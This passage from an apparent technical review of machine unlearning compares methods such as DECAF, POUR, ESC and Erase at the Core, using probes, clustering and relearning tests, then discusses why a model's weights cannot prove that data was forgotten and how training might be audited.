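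The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. Fine-tuning failed because its silhouette coefficient rose by 0.001, while DECAF passed with a fall of 0.002. The paper also tests only one forgotten class. The number of clusters is an indirect measure of forgetting, since a network could form nine clusters by merging cats with dogs and still keep the forgotten class separate. The networks may also have been weak, since the retrained one reached only 77.3% accuracy on its nine classes, compared with 94.7% for the same type of network in Gao and colleagues' tests.

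Relearning tests train the model on the forgotten data again and measure how long its accuracy takes to recover. The last column gives the anamnesis index, which is the unlearned model's relearning time divided by the retrained model's. An index of 1 means that the unlearned model has no head start. DECAF's index of 0.38 was the best of the approximate methods, but it means that the network relearned the class in 38% of the time a retrained network needed. That is a considerable head start, although Le and colleagues take the result as a sign of minimal residual influence. FCS passed the clustering test but had an index of only 0.04.

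Gao and colleagues object to measuring unlearning by relearning time because accuracy on the forgotten data is so easy to recover. This objection applies more to the raw time than to its ratio to the retrained network's time, since the retrained network also benefits from whatever general-purpose features make relearning easy.

DECAF's clearest advantage is speed. It took 9.6 seconds, compared with almost 19 minutes for retraining.

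### Methods that aim below the final layer

*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tries to change several layers of an image classifier at once by attaching small extra networks to four of its stages. At each stage, training pulls the representations of forgotten images towards those of retained images, while an extra classifier keeps the retained classes recognisable. Training gives deeper stages more weight because they carry more information about classes.

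After unlearning 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 never correctly classified an image from those classes. Its accuracy on test images from the other classes was 73.8%, compared with 76.5% before unlearning and 77.6% after retraining.

Two measures of the representation give different impressions of this result. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each pair of images is in one network's representation, does the same for a second network, and computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of measurements. On a scale where 100 means the same pattern of similarities, the unlearned network scored 38.7 against the original, while the retrained network scored 86.2. Lee and colleagues count a lower score as better, but these scores show that their method changed the representation of the forgotten images far more than leaving the classes out of training would have.

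The other measure, the information difference index, estimates how much the later layers reveal about the forgotten labels. The retrained network scores 0 and the original scores 1. If the original revealed 2.0 units, the retrained network 1.2 and the unlearned one 1.6, the index would be 0.5. Erase at the Core scored 0.05, while nine other methods scored between 0.40 and 0.87. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes removed, it scored 0.29 and the next best method scored 0.54. This is better evidence than CKA because the index's zero point is the retrained network, although the paper ignores the sign, so it treats removing too much the same as removing too little.

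The second method, POUR, starts from neural collapse. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, remove from each representation the part that lies along the forgotten class's weights *w*, using the projection

*P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ/‖*w*‖².

On CIFAR-10, this projection lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and left accuracy on the others at 95.0%. The paper proves that the projection is optimal for a fully collapsed network, because the remaining classes stay evenly spaced and the old classifier does not favor any of them for a forgotten image.

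That does not stop a new classifier from finding the class. In the earlier example, the projection sets the first number to zero. Spyware moves to (0, 0), ransomware to (0, 0.9) and benign apps to (0, −0.9), so spyware still has its own position. Suppose a new final layer gives every app a score of 0.4 for spyware, 0.9 times the second number for ransomware, and −0.9 times the second number for benign. Spyware then scores highest at (0, 0), where the other two classes score zero, and ransomware and benign each score highest at their own positions, with 0.81.

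The basic version of POUR also leaves the earlier layers unchanged. A second version uses only the forget set to retrain them, so that they produce the projected representation for forgotten images without a separate step. The resulting CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 0.4% of images in the forgotten class and 92.9% of the others.

Le and colleagues score this version of POUR by how closely its representations match a retrained network's, on forgotten and retained images together, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.42 and 0.68 for the original network, which had forgotten nothing. POUR did better than the other methods that used only the forget set, but by this measure it brought the representations hardly any closer to the retrained network's.

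ESC needs no training. It passes the images to be forgotten through the network, finds the directions in which their representations are largest, and projects those directions out. A second version, ESC-T, learns which parts of each direction to remove. To test the result, Lee and colleagues introduced the Knowledge Retention score, which is the accuracy of a linear probe on forgotten and remaining data. The table shows the probe's accuracy on forgotten training images after the researchers removed a tenth of the classes.

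| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.4% | 83.1% | 95.6% |
| Retrained | 41.3% | 54.7% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 83.0% | 40.7% | 64.6% |
| ESC | 8.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ESC-T | 29.5% | 8.6% | 1.4% |

Both versions score far below a retrained model. The probe's accuracy on test images of the remaining classes fell only slightly on two of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 70.5% to 65.7% with ESC. Like CLRP, the projection for multimodal models described earlier, ESC leaves the network's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can skip the projection. ESC also shrinks the forgotten representations towards zero, much as POUR does, so the low scores may depend partly on whether the probe could add a constant to each class's score.

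In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) instead train a small transformation placed after the frozen network. One part of its loss keeps retained representations where they are. The other part adds up the squared distances from each forgotten representation to those of images drawn from the whole dataset. That sum is smallest when every forgotten representation lands on the overall average, which would again gather them in one recognisable place. The first part of the loss may prevent this in practice, but this should be checked with a clustering test or a probe.

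### Names in a language model

In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between answers and internal values in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They made the model forget famous people, such as Stephen King, and then measured the attribute rate.

To compute the attribute rate, researchers feed the model a person's name and take the internal values at the name's last token (a word or part of a word). They use those values to rank the model's whole vocabulary. The rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that also appear in passages about the person, after common words have been filtered out. If 15 of the 50 were words such as "horror" and "novelist", the rate would be 30%.

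Researchers ran gradient ascent until the model stopped answering questions about a person correctly, or for at most 200 passes. They tried three versions, using passages about the person, the full name, or only the name's last token. Averaged over 20 people, all three left the attribute rate almost unchanged at every layer. The model had learned not to give the answers, but the name still called up related words inside it.

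Their own method lowered the attribute rate substantially in the middle and later layers. It finds internal signals that distinguish familiar names from invented ones, then trains the model to respond to the target's name as if it were unfamiliar. The comparison favours this method because it directly trains the values at the last token of the name, and the attribute rate is computed from those same values. The rate counts only related words, so a low value does not prove that the facts are gone.

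A separate test suggests that many facts remain after unlearning. Yamashita and colleagues stopped training before accuracy on other knowledge fell by more than 10%, and measured how often the model still gave correct facts about 100 people. The rate fell from 81.1% to 46.8% with their method and to between 65.5% and 69.1% with gradient ascent.

### Why the weights alone cannot prove unlearning

A probe or a relearning test can show that unlearning failed, but passing every available test does not prove that the data had no influence. Inspecting the weights does not prove it either. According to Lee and colleagues, Thudi and colleagues proved in 2022 that different datasets can lead to similar weights.

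It can be impossible to tell from a model's final weights which data produced them. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which is the average of its training data. Training on 1, 2 and 3 gives a weight of 2, and retraining without the 2 gives the same weight.

A log of every training step would not prove that a model was never trained on a particular sample. Training moves a weight according to the average slope over a small batch of samples, so a batch with slopes of 0.2 and 0.4 has the same effect as one with two slopes of 0.3. An operator could train on a disputed sample and later present a log that shows the genuine weights but replaces each batch containing the sample with another that has almost the same effect.

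An auditor therefore needs evidence about the procedure, which is also the basis of Bourtoule and colleagues' guarantee for sharding. Before training, the operator could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, so that nobody can swap samples afterwards. The batch order should come from a random number the operator did not choose; otherwise the operator could pick convenient substitutes in advance. With the code and saved copies of the weights, the auditor can rerun selected stretches of training and compare the results. A fingerprint of the final weights would then confirm that the audited model is the one in use.

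Such an audit is easiest with sharding, because the auditor needs to check only the shards that held deleted samples. Reruns on different hardware can give slightly different weights, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, which a forger could exploit. For approximate methods, the audit can confirm that the operator ran the stated edit, but not that the edit removes the data. Certificates can show this for convex models, but for most of the neural networks described here, tests provide the only evidence.

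### Privacy and detection need different tests

The natural standard for a privacy request is that an attacker should learn no more from the edited model than from one that never had the data, even if the attacker can read the model's internal values or train it further. If a probe scores far lower on the edited model than on a retrained one, the edit has removed more than this standard requires. This can even undermine privacy, because an unusually blank representation may reveal what the operator removed.

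Lee and colleagues disagree with using retraining as the standard for class removal, arguing that people who ask a model to forget something judge it by what it can still do. If the model still recognises them, they will hardly be reassured to learn that a retrained model would too. This demand is reasonable, but meeting it means removing an ability that may come partly from other people's data.

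Residual information may be harmless to a security team, which mainly needs reliable verdicts. If a malware detector has unlearned an obsolete family but its representation still separates that family's apps from others, the remaining information does no damage by itself. It could even help if attackers revive the family, because a new final layer might learn to recognise it from a few examples.

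Traces of an old mistake are more worrying because detectors receive regular updates. Suppose unlearning has stopped a detector from treating a commercial library as evidence that an app is harmless, but has changed only the final layer. The earlier layers still produce a strong signal for the library. If the library is common among harmless apps in the next month's data, a short round of fine-tuning could quickly restore its old weight, and malware that carries the library would pass again. Gao and colleagues describe a similar effect in image generators, where fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures has brought back erased content. Forgotten classes also returned in Park and colleagues' repeated edits.

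None of the experiments on residual information used malware or network traffic, so nobody knows how common this problem is in detectors. An operator could test for it by applying the next routine update to a copy of the edited detector and to a detector retrained without the faulty data, then counting how often the old error occurs in each before and after the update. If the error appears in both, the new data are causing it, and better unlearning would not have helped. If it appears only in the edited detector, residual information is the likely cause, and the operator should retrain before releasing the update.
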